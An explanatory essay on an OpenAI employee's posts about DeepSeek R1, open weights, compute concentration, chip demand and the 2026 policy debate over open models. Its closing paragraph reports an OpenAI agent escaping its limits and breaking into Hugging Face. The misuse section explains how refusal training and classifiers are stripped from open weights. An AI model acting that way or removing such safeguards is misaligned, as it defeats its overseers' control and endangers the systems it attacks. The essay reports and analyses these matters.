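# roon on DeepSeek, open-weight models and competition from China

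## Who roon is and what DeepSeek released

roon is the pseudonym of an employee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who posts on X as @tszzl. Many people who work on AI read him. In early 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes on Substack as thezvi, introduced him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and roon wrote in the same exchange that he was speaking as someone at OpenAI. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who was arguing with him at the time, put his audience at hundreds of thousands. Both descriptions are about a year older than his posts on DeepSeek. roon called himself generally optimistic about AI, and added that when a product release had worried him he had taken it to OpenAI's leadership. His employer has a stake in what follows, since it sells access to models that compete with DeepSeek's free ones.

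DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that owned many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. In January 2025 it released R1 for free. The model was nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest on the market. roon's posts over the following days are about who gains when strong models become cheap and free to copy.

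### Open weights, open source and APIs

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

Most frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, keep their weights files private. OpenAI offered o1 through ChatGPT and through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's machines and get an answer back. The customer pays by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI can log the requests, change the model or cut the customer off.

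An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek cannot recall R1 or see what people do with their copies. It also serves R1 through its own app and API, which confused much of the early discussion. People who used the app in January 2025 sent their data to servers in China, but those who ran the weights on their own machines or rented R1 from an American host did not.

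Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. DeepSeek released weights and unusually detailed reports but kept its training data private. Nearly everyone in the January argument, including roon, wrote "open source" when they meant open weights.

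### V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it released on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It can do this because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", plus one that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

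The saving is easy to estimate. A standard rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 18 times as much computation as V3. But the design doesn't reduce memory use. A machine running V3 still has to hold all 671 billion parameters, which take up around 700 gigabytes, far more memory than a laptop has.

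R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem in a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but hid the chain of steps from users and did not publish the method. DeepSeek displayed the chain and described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek first applied it to V3's base model with no worked examples at all, and named the result R1-Zero. For each problem the model writes a group of answers. A program then marks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Each answer gets a score relative to its group:

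Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and r is the set of rewards for the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Other methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. This method uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

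On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1 proper, DeepSeek therefore started by training on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of good reasoning, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, retrained the base model on both sets, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

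DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. This produced six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. People who said in January 2025 that they were running R1 on a laptop were almost always running one of these.

DeepSeek reported the following scores for R1 and for the December 2024 version of o1:

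| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human entrants) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.8% | 91.8% |

The o1 column comes from OpenAI's publications because DeepSeek had trouble reaching the o1 API from mainland China. On these numbers, R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming and somewhat behind in science.

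Outside testers mostly agreed that R1 was close to o1, with reservations. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote blind between two models' answers, R1 ranked third overall, level with o1. The researcher Jenia Jitsev tried it on simply worded logic puzzles and found it well behind even o1's preview version, though clearly ahead of every other open model. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, thought it was a really good model but not generally better than o1 or Anthropic's Claude. He thought the public was astonished because many people had only ever used the weaker free chatbots.

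The price gap was much wider than any gap in quality. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, and expressly allowed others to distil from the model. It had originally released V3's weights under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses.

### What the $5.5 million paid for

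Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from the claim that DeepSeek had built its model for about $5.5 million. The figure is real, but it is for V3 and is narrowly defined.

The V3 report lists 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chip, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000.

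DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the figure is what renting the same chips for the final run would have cost. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the cluster itself. The run used 2,048 H800s. At $25,000 each, a common price at the time for the similar H100, the chips alone would have cost about $50 million.

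Estimates of the full cost were far higher. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost $500 million or more a year. The technologist Nabeel Qureshi guessed that the company had spent over $1 billion on GPUs. Neither had seen DeepSeek's accounts, so their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The policy analyst Dean Ball probably described the $5.5 million figure most usefully, as the marginal cost of another training run for a company that already had the machines and the staff.

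The $5.5 million figure also leaves out the step from V3 to R1, as critics often pointed out. DeepSeek put the cost of that step at only $294,000 when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. That estimate again assumed $2 per GPU-hour and excluded the research behind the step. Most of the gap between $5.5 million and the real cost of R1 is therefore spending on people, hardware and experiments.

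Some people thought the number was false. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. The accusation was serious because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they had covered the H100 from the start. Nvidia designed the H800, with slower links between chips, to comply with the first version of the rules, and sold it in China until the US barred those sales too in October 2023.

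DeepSeek's figure for the V3 run is plausible, even if the company owned many more chips than it used for that run. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a sixth of the H800's rated peak for the low-precision arithmetic V3 mostly used, and a normal rate for a large training run.

### December 2024 to 29 January 2025

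- **26 December:** DeepSeek releases V3. Markets do not react.
- **11 January:** The DeepSeek app appears in Apple's App Store.
- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases R1. Markets do not react to this either.
- **25–26 January:** Over the weekend the app reaches number one on the US iPhone chart. On its way up it was getting about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide, as many as Claude's app had managed in the previous month.
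- **27 January:** Nvidia's shares fall 17%, which wipes out nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss of value for any company up to then. DeepSeek restricts new registrations. President Trump calls the release a wake-up call for American industry and, late in the day, threatens tariffs on chips from Taiwan.
- **28 January:** Nvidia rises almost 9% and recovers a little under half of the loss.

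The share price is a poor guide to what R1 meant, because the weights, the report and the prices had been public for a week before investors sold. The main change over that weekend was that more people had heard of DeepSeek.

Commentators repeatedly raised two worries about the labs. One was that frontier models had become commoditised, meaning that many suppliers offered similar quality, so none could charge much. The other was that OpenAI and its American rivals had no moat, meaning no lasting advantage that would keep competitors from catching up. Nvidia's fall added a third worry, about compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they supply. Investors asked who would buy all those chips if a good model needed so little compute.

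### roon's posts and how they survive

roon's known posts on these matters are few:

- **By 27 January 2025:** four short paragraphs on commoditised models, the concentration of compute, and whether open models matter on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.
- **By 29 January 2025:** a list of possible reasons for Nvidia's fall, harsher limits on its foreign sales among them.
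- **28 or 29 January 2025:** a remark on how little the markets moved after Trump's tariff threat.
- **April 2026:** on diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others, in this case the ability to train powerful models.

The January posts survive mainly as quotations in Mowshowitz's newsletters. His 27 January newsletter gathered DeepSeek news from the previous Thursday onward, so roon may have written the first of the posts at the end of R1's first week. No earlier comment by roon on R1 has been found, and none on V3. This is only weak evidence that he kept quiet, because he said in the 2024 exchange on thezvi that he deletes posts when the risk of misunderstanding is high.

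The wording of the four paragraphs from January 2025 may also not be exactly roon's. In 2024 roon was writing "buncha" and "imo", often without capitals. The four paragraphs have full punctuation and a capital at the start of every sentence, and they use the phrase "floating-point operations", where people in the field nearly always write "flops". A person or program seems to have tidied them. The same newsletter quotes Teknium, a developer of open models, on the trouble that long texts will cause for "operating systems (OS)". Teknium almost certainly wrote "OS" and meant open source. Similar editing could have slightly changed the meaning of roon's sentences, and the four paragraphs may be one post or several run together. Their general sense is clear enough to argue with, but an argument shouldn't depend much on any single word in them.

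## The claim that cheaper models make computing power matter more

roon's January 2025 post starts with two conditional claims. If frontier models become commoditised, he wrote, "compute concentration matters even more". It also matters even more if labs can train better models with fewer operations. By compute concentration he presumably meant that a few companies own most of the chips. He went on to call compute "the primary means of production of the future" and said that "owning more will always be good".

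DeepSeek made both conditions look likely, since R1 was cheap to train and its method was public. But either can hold without the other. A lab could cut its training costs and keep the method secret, in which case nothing becomes commoditised. Or every lab could learn the same very expensive method. Few people in the field doubted that compute would still matter, so the part of the claim that needs testing is that it would matter "even more".

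### If training takes fewer operations

Take one lab with 100,000 chips and another with 2,000, and suppose both become ten times more efficient. The large lab can now do what used to take a million chips, and the small one what used to take 20,000. Whether the large lab's lead has grown depends on how one measures it:

| Measure of the large lab's lead | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of compute | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
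| Difference in compute, in old chips | 98,000 | 980,000 |
| Difference in capability, if each tenfold rise in compute adds 10 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| Difference in prediction error (before = 100) | 100 | 70 |

Multiplying both labs' compute by ten adds 10 points to each lab's capability, so the lead stays at 17 points. This assumes capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the main model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

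In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that developers on small, fixed budgets will end up close to the leaders, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. They use a fitted law for prediction error, which is how badly a model guesses the next word. In this law, the avoidable part of the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155. If two labs each use ten times as much compute, the avoidable error of each falls by 30%, and so does the difference between them.

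*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right measure depends on what people want from a model. It gives the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually catch up. The other wants the agent to finish the longest task it can. Task length has no ceiling, so more compute keeps helping.

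roon's "even more" is easiest to defend where quantity counts. If a lab runs AI agents that each need one chip, a tenfold gain in running efficiency takes its lead from 98,000 agents to 980,000. But roon's sentence was about training models, not running them.

Mowshowitz disagreed with roon on this point. He thought compute would still matter a lot in every scenario with strong AI, but not "even more". He gave no argument, though the unchanged ratio is a good one. Pilz, Heim and Brown had worked out that argument more than a year earlier in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Efficiency also raises the performance the biggest spenders can reach, so they keep their lead unless performance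 hits a ceiling. In their model, shared efficiency gains only preserve that lead, which widens when the biggest spenders raise their budgets faster than everyone else or keep new methods to themselves.

A better argument for roon's claim is that large labs may gain more from a new method than small ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If a discovery gave the lab with 100,000 chips a 29-fold gain and the lab with 2,000 only a 7.9-fold gain, the ratio of their effective computing power would rise from 50:1 to about 180:1.

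This mechanism can make computing power matter "even more", but it may not apply to DeepSeek. The models in the experiment had at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations. The researchers also treated mixture of experts, the design that made V3 cheap, as a fixed twofold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past methods favoured large scale only because labs were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large models.

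### If frontier models are commoditised

Suppose one model scores 30 points above another, 20 of them because its makers have better methods and 10 because they have more compute. If the rival learns the methods, the lead shrinks to 10 points. Compute then explains all of the lead instead of a third, but it still contributes only 10 points. roon is right about compute's share of the lead, but wrong if he meant that compute adds more points to it.

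Compute's share of model performance seems to have risen. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on a broad knowledge test from the effects of shared methods and company-specific methods. Compute accounted for 77% of performance for the best model in the first part of the period and 88% for the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Over the same period, the compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5.

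Two of their other results support roon's claim less. On a mathematics test, compute's share fell from 75% to 73%. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, mostly because of better methods. Customers who need only a modest model therefore depend less and less on whoever has the most chips.

roon may have been thinking of money and not of test scores. When one ingredient of a product becomes plentiful, profit tends to move to whatever stays scarce. If anyone can get a model as good as o1, customers still need chips to run it. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is a good example. According to *The Warring States Period*, it rented out spare capacity when its models were no longer competitive, and Anthropic alone was to pay $1.25 billion a month. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes a similar scarcity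 at Microsoft, which missed investors' growth expectations for its cloud business because it kept chips for its own products.

Frontier models are only partly commoditised, however. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Over three years, a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark results, yet handled under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If the models were interchangeable, the open ones would have taken nearly the whole market at that discount.

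### Nvidia's fall and the Jevons paradox

By 29 January 2025 roon had also listed possible reasons for the fall in Nvidia's share price. Traders might expect much harsher sanctions on its foreign sales, or they might think that a very good open model would wreck the funding of several American labs, which would then buy fewer chips. He rejected the idea that the world would need less compute, writing that people would want more of it "until the heat death of the universe".

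He ends his point about the labs by saying that the loss of their funding would decrease "overall monopsony power". A monopsony is a market with a single dominant buyer, who can push prices down. If some labs stopped buying chips, the remaining buyers would normally have more of this power, not less. roon may have meant the labs' combined spending power or their monopoly power, which is the ability to charge high prices for their models. Either would fit the rest of his sentence.

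People who agreed with him about demand usually cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI as the market fell, and Mowshowitz also expected demand for Nvidia's chips to rise on balance.

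Whether the paradox holds depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price. Suppose a new model does the same work in a tenth of the chip time and sells for a tenth of the price. Demand for chips doubles if people then use 20 times as much AI, and halves if they use five times as much. It stays the same if they use ten times as much, which economists call a price elasticity of one.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity at just above one, using day-to-day differences in what companies charge to run the same model. At 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise demand for chips by about a quarter. But they doubt that the paradox holds for the whole market in the short run, because some of the measured response comes from customers switching suppliers, which doesn't increase total use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, points to an even weaker response, with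 models that cost 10% less getting only 0.5–0.7% more use.

We can learn little from these estimates about products that nobody would have built at the old price. The estimates also leave out customers who spend the savings on better models. Models as good as the best of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, probably because customers moved up to better models. That move is good for chip demand even if nobody uses more tokens.

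### Capital spending after R1

AI spending has risen, as roon expected. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Wells Fargo analysts who said capital spending on AI, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, had grown 70% over the previous 12 months. That was 50 percentage points more than analysts had forecast a year earlier, around the time of the DeepSeek panic.

Amazon spent about $130 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, according to Quartz. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend more than $630 billion that year. Goldman (2026) reported in April that the four had spent over $130 billion in a single quarter. By July the average analyst estimate had reached $724 billion for 2026 and nearly $950 billion for 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

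These figures are strong evidence against the idea that R1 would shrink demand for chips. They are weaker evidence that cheap models caused the growth, because the companies were also competing with each other and buying for demand they expected years later.

Signs of trouble appeared in the summer of 2026. In June the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that Silicon Data's LLM Expenditure Index, one measure of the market, had started to fall. Roytburg (2026) reported this in September in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, along with newer data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. The price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents, and the top 1% of spenders had cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that many engineers take August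 off.

Customers can spend less and still use more tokens. Anthropic's price fell 22% from the start of August, and a customer who spends 10% less at that discount gets about 15% more tokens. That increase falls short of the Jevons break-even point, at which extra use fully offsets the lower price. Demand for chips would therefore fall if the lower price came from using fewer chips per token, but it would rise if the labs simply accepted thinner profits. The claim that "owning more will always be good" also leaves out what the chips cost. Whether demand for chips rises or falls, cheap tokens can hurt companies that borrowed to build data centres, and Morgan Stanley saw up to $300 billion of their bonds as vulnerable.

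### Methods and compute as moats

roon's argument implies that computing power protects a lab from competitors far more than its methods do. Policy analyst Dean Ball agreed that methods offer little protection. He described the reasoning approach as an algorithm, just lines of code, and said such things provide no moat. He had bet that a Chinese lab would replicate o1 within three months of its release. Mowshowitz gave him credit for the bet but thought "no moats" went too far, since R1 had come sooner and was better than people had good reason to expect.

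Ball also denied that R1 showed compute no longer mattered, and the two views are compatible. DeepSeek could copy the idea behind o1, but OpenAI could copy DeepSeek's published methods for saving compute and apply them to far more chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, makes the general point that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from a technique. Distillation is the main exception, because it helps the follower more. Epoch tentatively guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

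A lab without enough chips will probably fall behind, but having plenty is not enough, because a lab can waste them. SpaceX had chips to spare because its models had fallen behind. Microsoft's shares were down 21% for the year by July 2026 because investors thought it was losing ground, despite more than $190 billion of expected capital spending. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how well they use compute.

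roon's colleagues at OpenAI reacted along similar lines:

- **Sam Altman**, the chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", as Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported. In the same post he said that more compute was more important than ever to OpenAI's mission.
- **Mark Chen**, the chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Labs could now put compute into both pre-training and reasoning, and OpenAI would push hard on both.
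- **Noam Brown**, a researcher, said better algorithms and scaling were complementary: algorithms bend the curve that relates performance to compute, and scaling moves a lab further along it.
- **Stephen McAleer**, also a researcher, said R1 showed how much a reasoning model could do with little compute, and invited people to imagine one with a lot.

Only Altman made a claim as strong as roon's. Brown's and McAleer's remarks support the milder claim that efficiency doesn't replace compute. Chen's point is probably the best reason to think compute became more important around this time, because reasoning gave labs a new way to improve performance by using more compute. But that point depends on reasoning models, and it would have held even if R1 had been expensive.

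### OpenAI's interest in the claim

The argument was convenient for OpenAI, roon's employer. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. A week later investors were asking whether anyone needed so many chips. When roon answered that cheap models made chips more valuable, he was defending the company's largest planned expense, whether or not he meant to. He may also own shares in OpenAI, though he hasn't said so in the posts discussed here.

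None of this makes the claim false, but it is a good reason to check whether people with different interests shared it, and several did. DeepSeek's own chief executive had called restrictions on chips his company's biggest obstacle. Ball was sceptical of those restrictions but still thought compute mattered. The technology writer Jon Stokes shared roon's stronger view. He thought R1 had shown that GPUs were more valuable than people had assumed, because its kind of reasoning uses so many of them.

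The claim also suits OpenAI less well than it first appears. Its premise is that frontier models may become commoditised, which would hurt a company that sells them. OpenAI also rented much of its computing power from Microsoft at the time. If owning compute matters most, companies that own data centres, such as Microsoft and Google, are in the strongest position.

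## The claim that open weights empower whoever owns the most computers

In the rest of his January 2025 post, roon applied the same view of compute to open models. He called them "a bit of a red herring on the path to acceptable ASI futures", meaning a distraction from whatever will decide how superintelligence turns out. He wrote that free weights distribute power "to the compute-rich" rather than to all of humanity.

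Many supporters of open models hope for the opposite. Scott Alexander described their hope in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If AI becomes central to the economy, he wrote, open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

### From free weights to unequal power

roon gave only his conclusion. The reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

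1. Anyone can copy a weights file for almost nothing.
2. Running the model takes chips, for as long as it runs.
3. Once AI does most of the valuable work, influence depends on how many copies someone can run and for how long.
4. If everyone has the same weights, influence therefore follows compute, and the ranking of the compute-rich over everyone else stays as it was.

The claim's weak point is its assumption that influence grows with the number of copies of a model someone can run. This makes sense for work that many copies can share, such as research or trading, but less sense for a patient who wants a diagnosis, because one good answer is enough.

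Free weights can still move power between large companies. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips, and ignore for now that people can rent access:

| Owner | Chips | Copies while the weights are private | Copies once the weights are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that made the model | 100,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Cloud company with no model of its own | 300,000 | 0 | 37,500 |
| Small firm | 8 | 0 | 1 |
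| Person with a laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this made-up case, the release ends the lab's monopoly, but nearly all the gain goes to another giant. The small firm gets one copy out of about 50,000. This fits well with roon's statement that free weights do distribute power, but not to everyone.

### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much hardware a free model can require. It was close to the best closed models of the time, though Moonshot AI conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5 and 71.3 for Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5 and 44.5 for Sol.

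Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. As with DeepSeek's V3, a machine running the model has to hold all of its parameters. Moonshot stores most weights in a compact format of about four bits each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, more than twice that of V3.

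| Hardware | Memory | Room for K3? |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB | 0.5 TB | No |
| One server with 8 Nvidia H200 chips | 1.13 TB | No |
| One server with 8 newer Nvidia B300 chips | 2.3 TB | Yes |
| Four servers with 8 older H100 chips each | 2.56 TB | Yes |

vLLM is a widely used program for running models. Its deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, sets the minimum at eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips and recommends several servers for production traffic. For the older H200, vLLM recommends two servers.

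If each copy of the model runs on eight newer chips, someone with 8 chips can run one copy and someone with 100,000 can run 12,500. The gap in output is probably wider than that, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more for this reason, and the owner of 8 can't build one. Still, one copy can handle many conversations at once. One of vLLM's setups supports up to 56 simultaneous requests on 16 chips, so even a single copy could serve a small office.

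The largest open-weight models have become harder to run at home. In November 2025, InfoQ (2025) reported that the developer Awni Hannun had run K3's predecessor, the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, on two desktop Macs at about 15 tokens per second. K3 needs roughly the memory of three of the largest desktop Macs just to hold its weights.

### What people without chips gain

Most people who use K3 will never own a machine that can hold it, but they can rent access to one. *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter Latent Space, listed Baseten, Modal, Fireworks, Together, Nebius and DigitalOcean among the companies that offered K3 on the day the weights came out. Moonshot itself charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, costs about 15 cents.

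It is also possible to rent a whole private copy. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour and had it answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. A year at that rate would cost about $560,000, which is too much for most people but cheap for a medium-sized company. Renters therefore need enough money, but they don't need to own any chips.

roon could reply that renters depend on owners. If AI work became valuable enough, a cloud company might keep its chips for itself, as Microsoft did in 2026 when it favoured its own products over its cloud customers. Competition among hosts protects renters only while there are chips to spare. Free weights also don't guarantee low prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for closed models. Its output tokens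 cost nearly seven times what DeepSeek charged for R1's.

Small models are a better answer to roon, because people can run them on machines they already own. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Willison reported in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that, by OpenAI's own tests, the larger one nearly matched its o4-mini model and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller one gave results similar to o3-mini and runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI was about to release o3-mini when roon wrote his post, so in about six months a model of roughly that quality could run on a laptop instead of in a data centre. Latent Space also relayed a report that a ten-year-old PC with no graphics chip ran a compressed 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba at 5 to 10 tokens per second.

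An open-weight model that runs on a laptop lets the laptop's owner do things that were impossible before. It doesn't change who has the most power, since the large companies have better models and run far more copies. roon's argument is about relative power, but people often care more about what they can do than about how they compare with others.

Free weights also let users modify a model and keep it. A hospital can train one on its own records without sending them elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. This is a practical concern, because in 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 for a time. Someone with a copy of K3 and the chips to run it faces no such risk, although Moonshot keeps some control through its licence. The licence requires hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year to have a separate agreement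 with Moonshot.

People can use an open model but can't improve on it the way its makers can, because that takes enormous compute. Alexander makes this point in a footnote on why he and others objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to publish its work. They had assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone with a copy could carry on the research. The need for compute is good support for roon's claim, and Alexander finds it reassuring.

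### Misuse

roon's post is about who holds power. He gave no view in it on criminals or terrorists using open models, though "acceptable ASI futures" is a broad enough phrase to cover them. Mowshowitz raised the subject in his reply. He wrote that "who has what access to the best models for what purposes" was very much not a red herring.

He has a point, because harm doesn't depend on relative power the way influence does. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network may need only one copy of a capable model, and it doesn't help the hospital that a company elsewhere is running 12,500 copies.

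A company can cut off people who misuse a closed model, but it can't recall weights it has released. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Users can also remove the safeguards. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers. People who run their own copy can leave out the classifiers. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training on examples of obedient answers can overwrite them, usually with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. K3's size offers some protection because retraining a model normally takes more memory than running it, though a well-funded group could rent the machines.

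One possible remedy is to remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a method called GRAM, which confines such knowledge to separate modules that a developer can take out. In early experiments, restoring the knowledge through retraining was about as hard as when the material had been left out of the training data. thezvi notes in *AI #176 Part 2* that nobody has tried GRAM at frontier scale, and that it can't separate abilities that are the same, such as finding a software flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it.

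Mowshowitz also admits there that supporters of open models were right about the earlier ones, which did much less harm than he and others had expected. He now thinks serious danger starts somewhere between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and its stronger model Mythos, which is especially good at hacking. According to Latent Space, K3 ranks above Opus 4.8 in several independent tests. If his estimate and those results are right, open models had reached the edge of the dangerous range by July 2026. In late July, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz predicted open models with Mythos-level abilities within a year.

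Alexander expects trouble too, but he doesn't want to spend political effort on preventing it. He thinks criminals with open models would first cause visible but survivable damage, perhaps billions of dollars in hacking losses, and that governments would then clamp down. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, where most past attempts by non-state groups killed nobody. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects a single small attack to bring a ban. He acknowledges the argument's main weakness, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be no small attack before a very deadly one.

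### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

By July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with a letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories.

The letter presents competition from open models as a way to keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". roon had written nearly the opposite. But the signatories also ask policymakers to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, which would hardly be necessary if free weights were enough. Many of the best-known signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, CoreWeave and Microsoft itself, sell or rent computing power. Their support is what one would expect if roon is right, since free models make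 chips more useful to customers. Hundreds of smaller companies with few chips of their own also signed or supported the letter, presumably because they want cheap models that no supplier can take away.

On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a company might miss or hide in a closed one. They also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

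Supporters had a recent example from that month, when an OpenAI model acting as an agent escaped its limits and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a closed model had blocked essential forensic work during the incident and that an open one had helped contain the intrusion. This is plausible, because a classifier that looks for attack code will also block someone studying an attack. But Nvidia benefits from open models, and one incident is little evidence of whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

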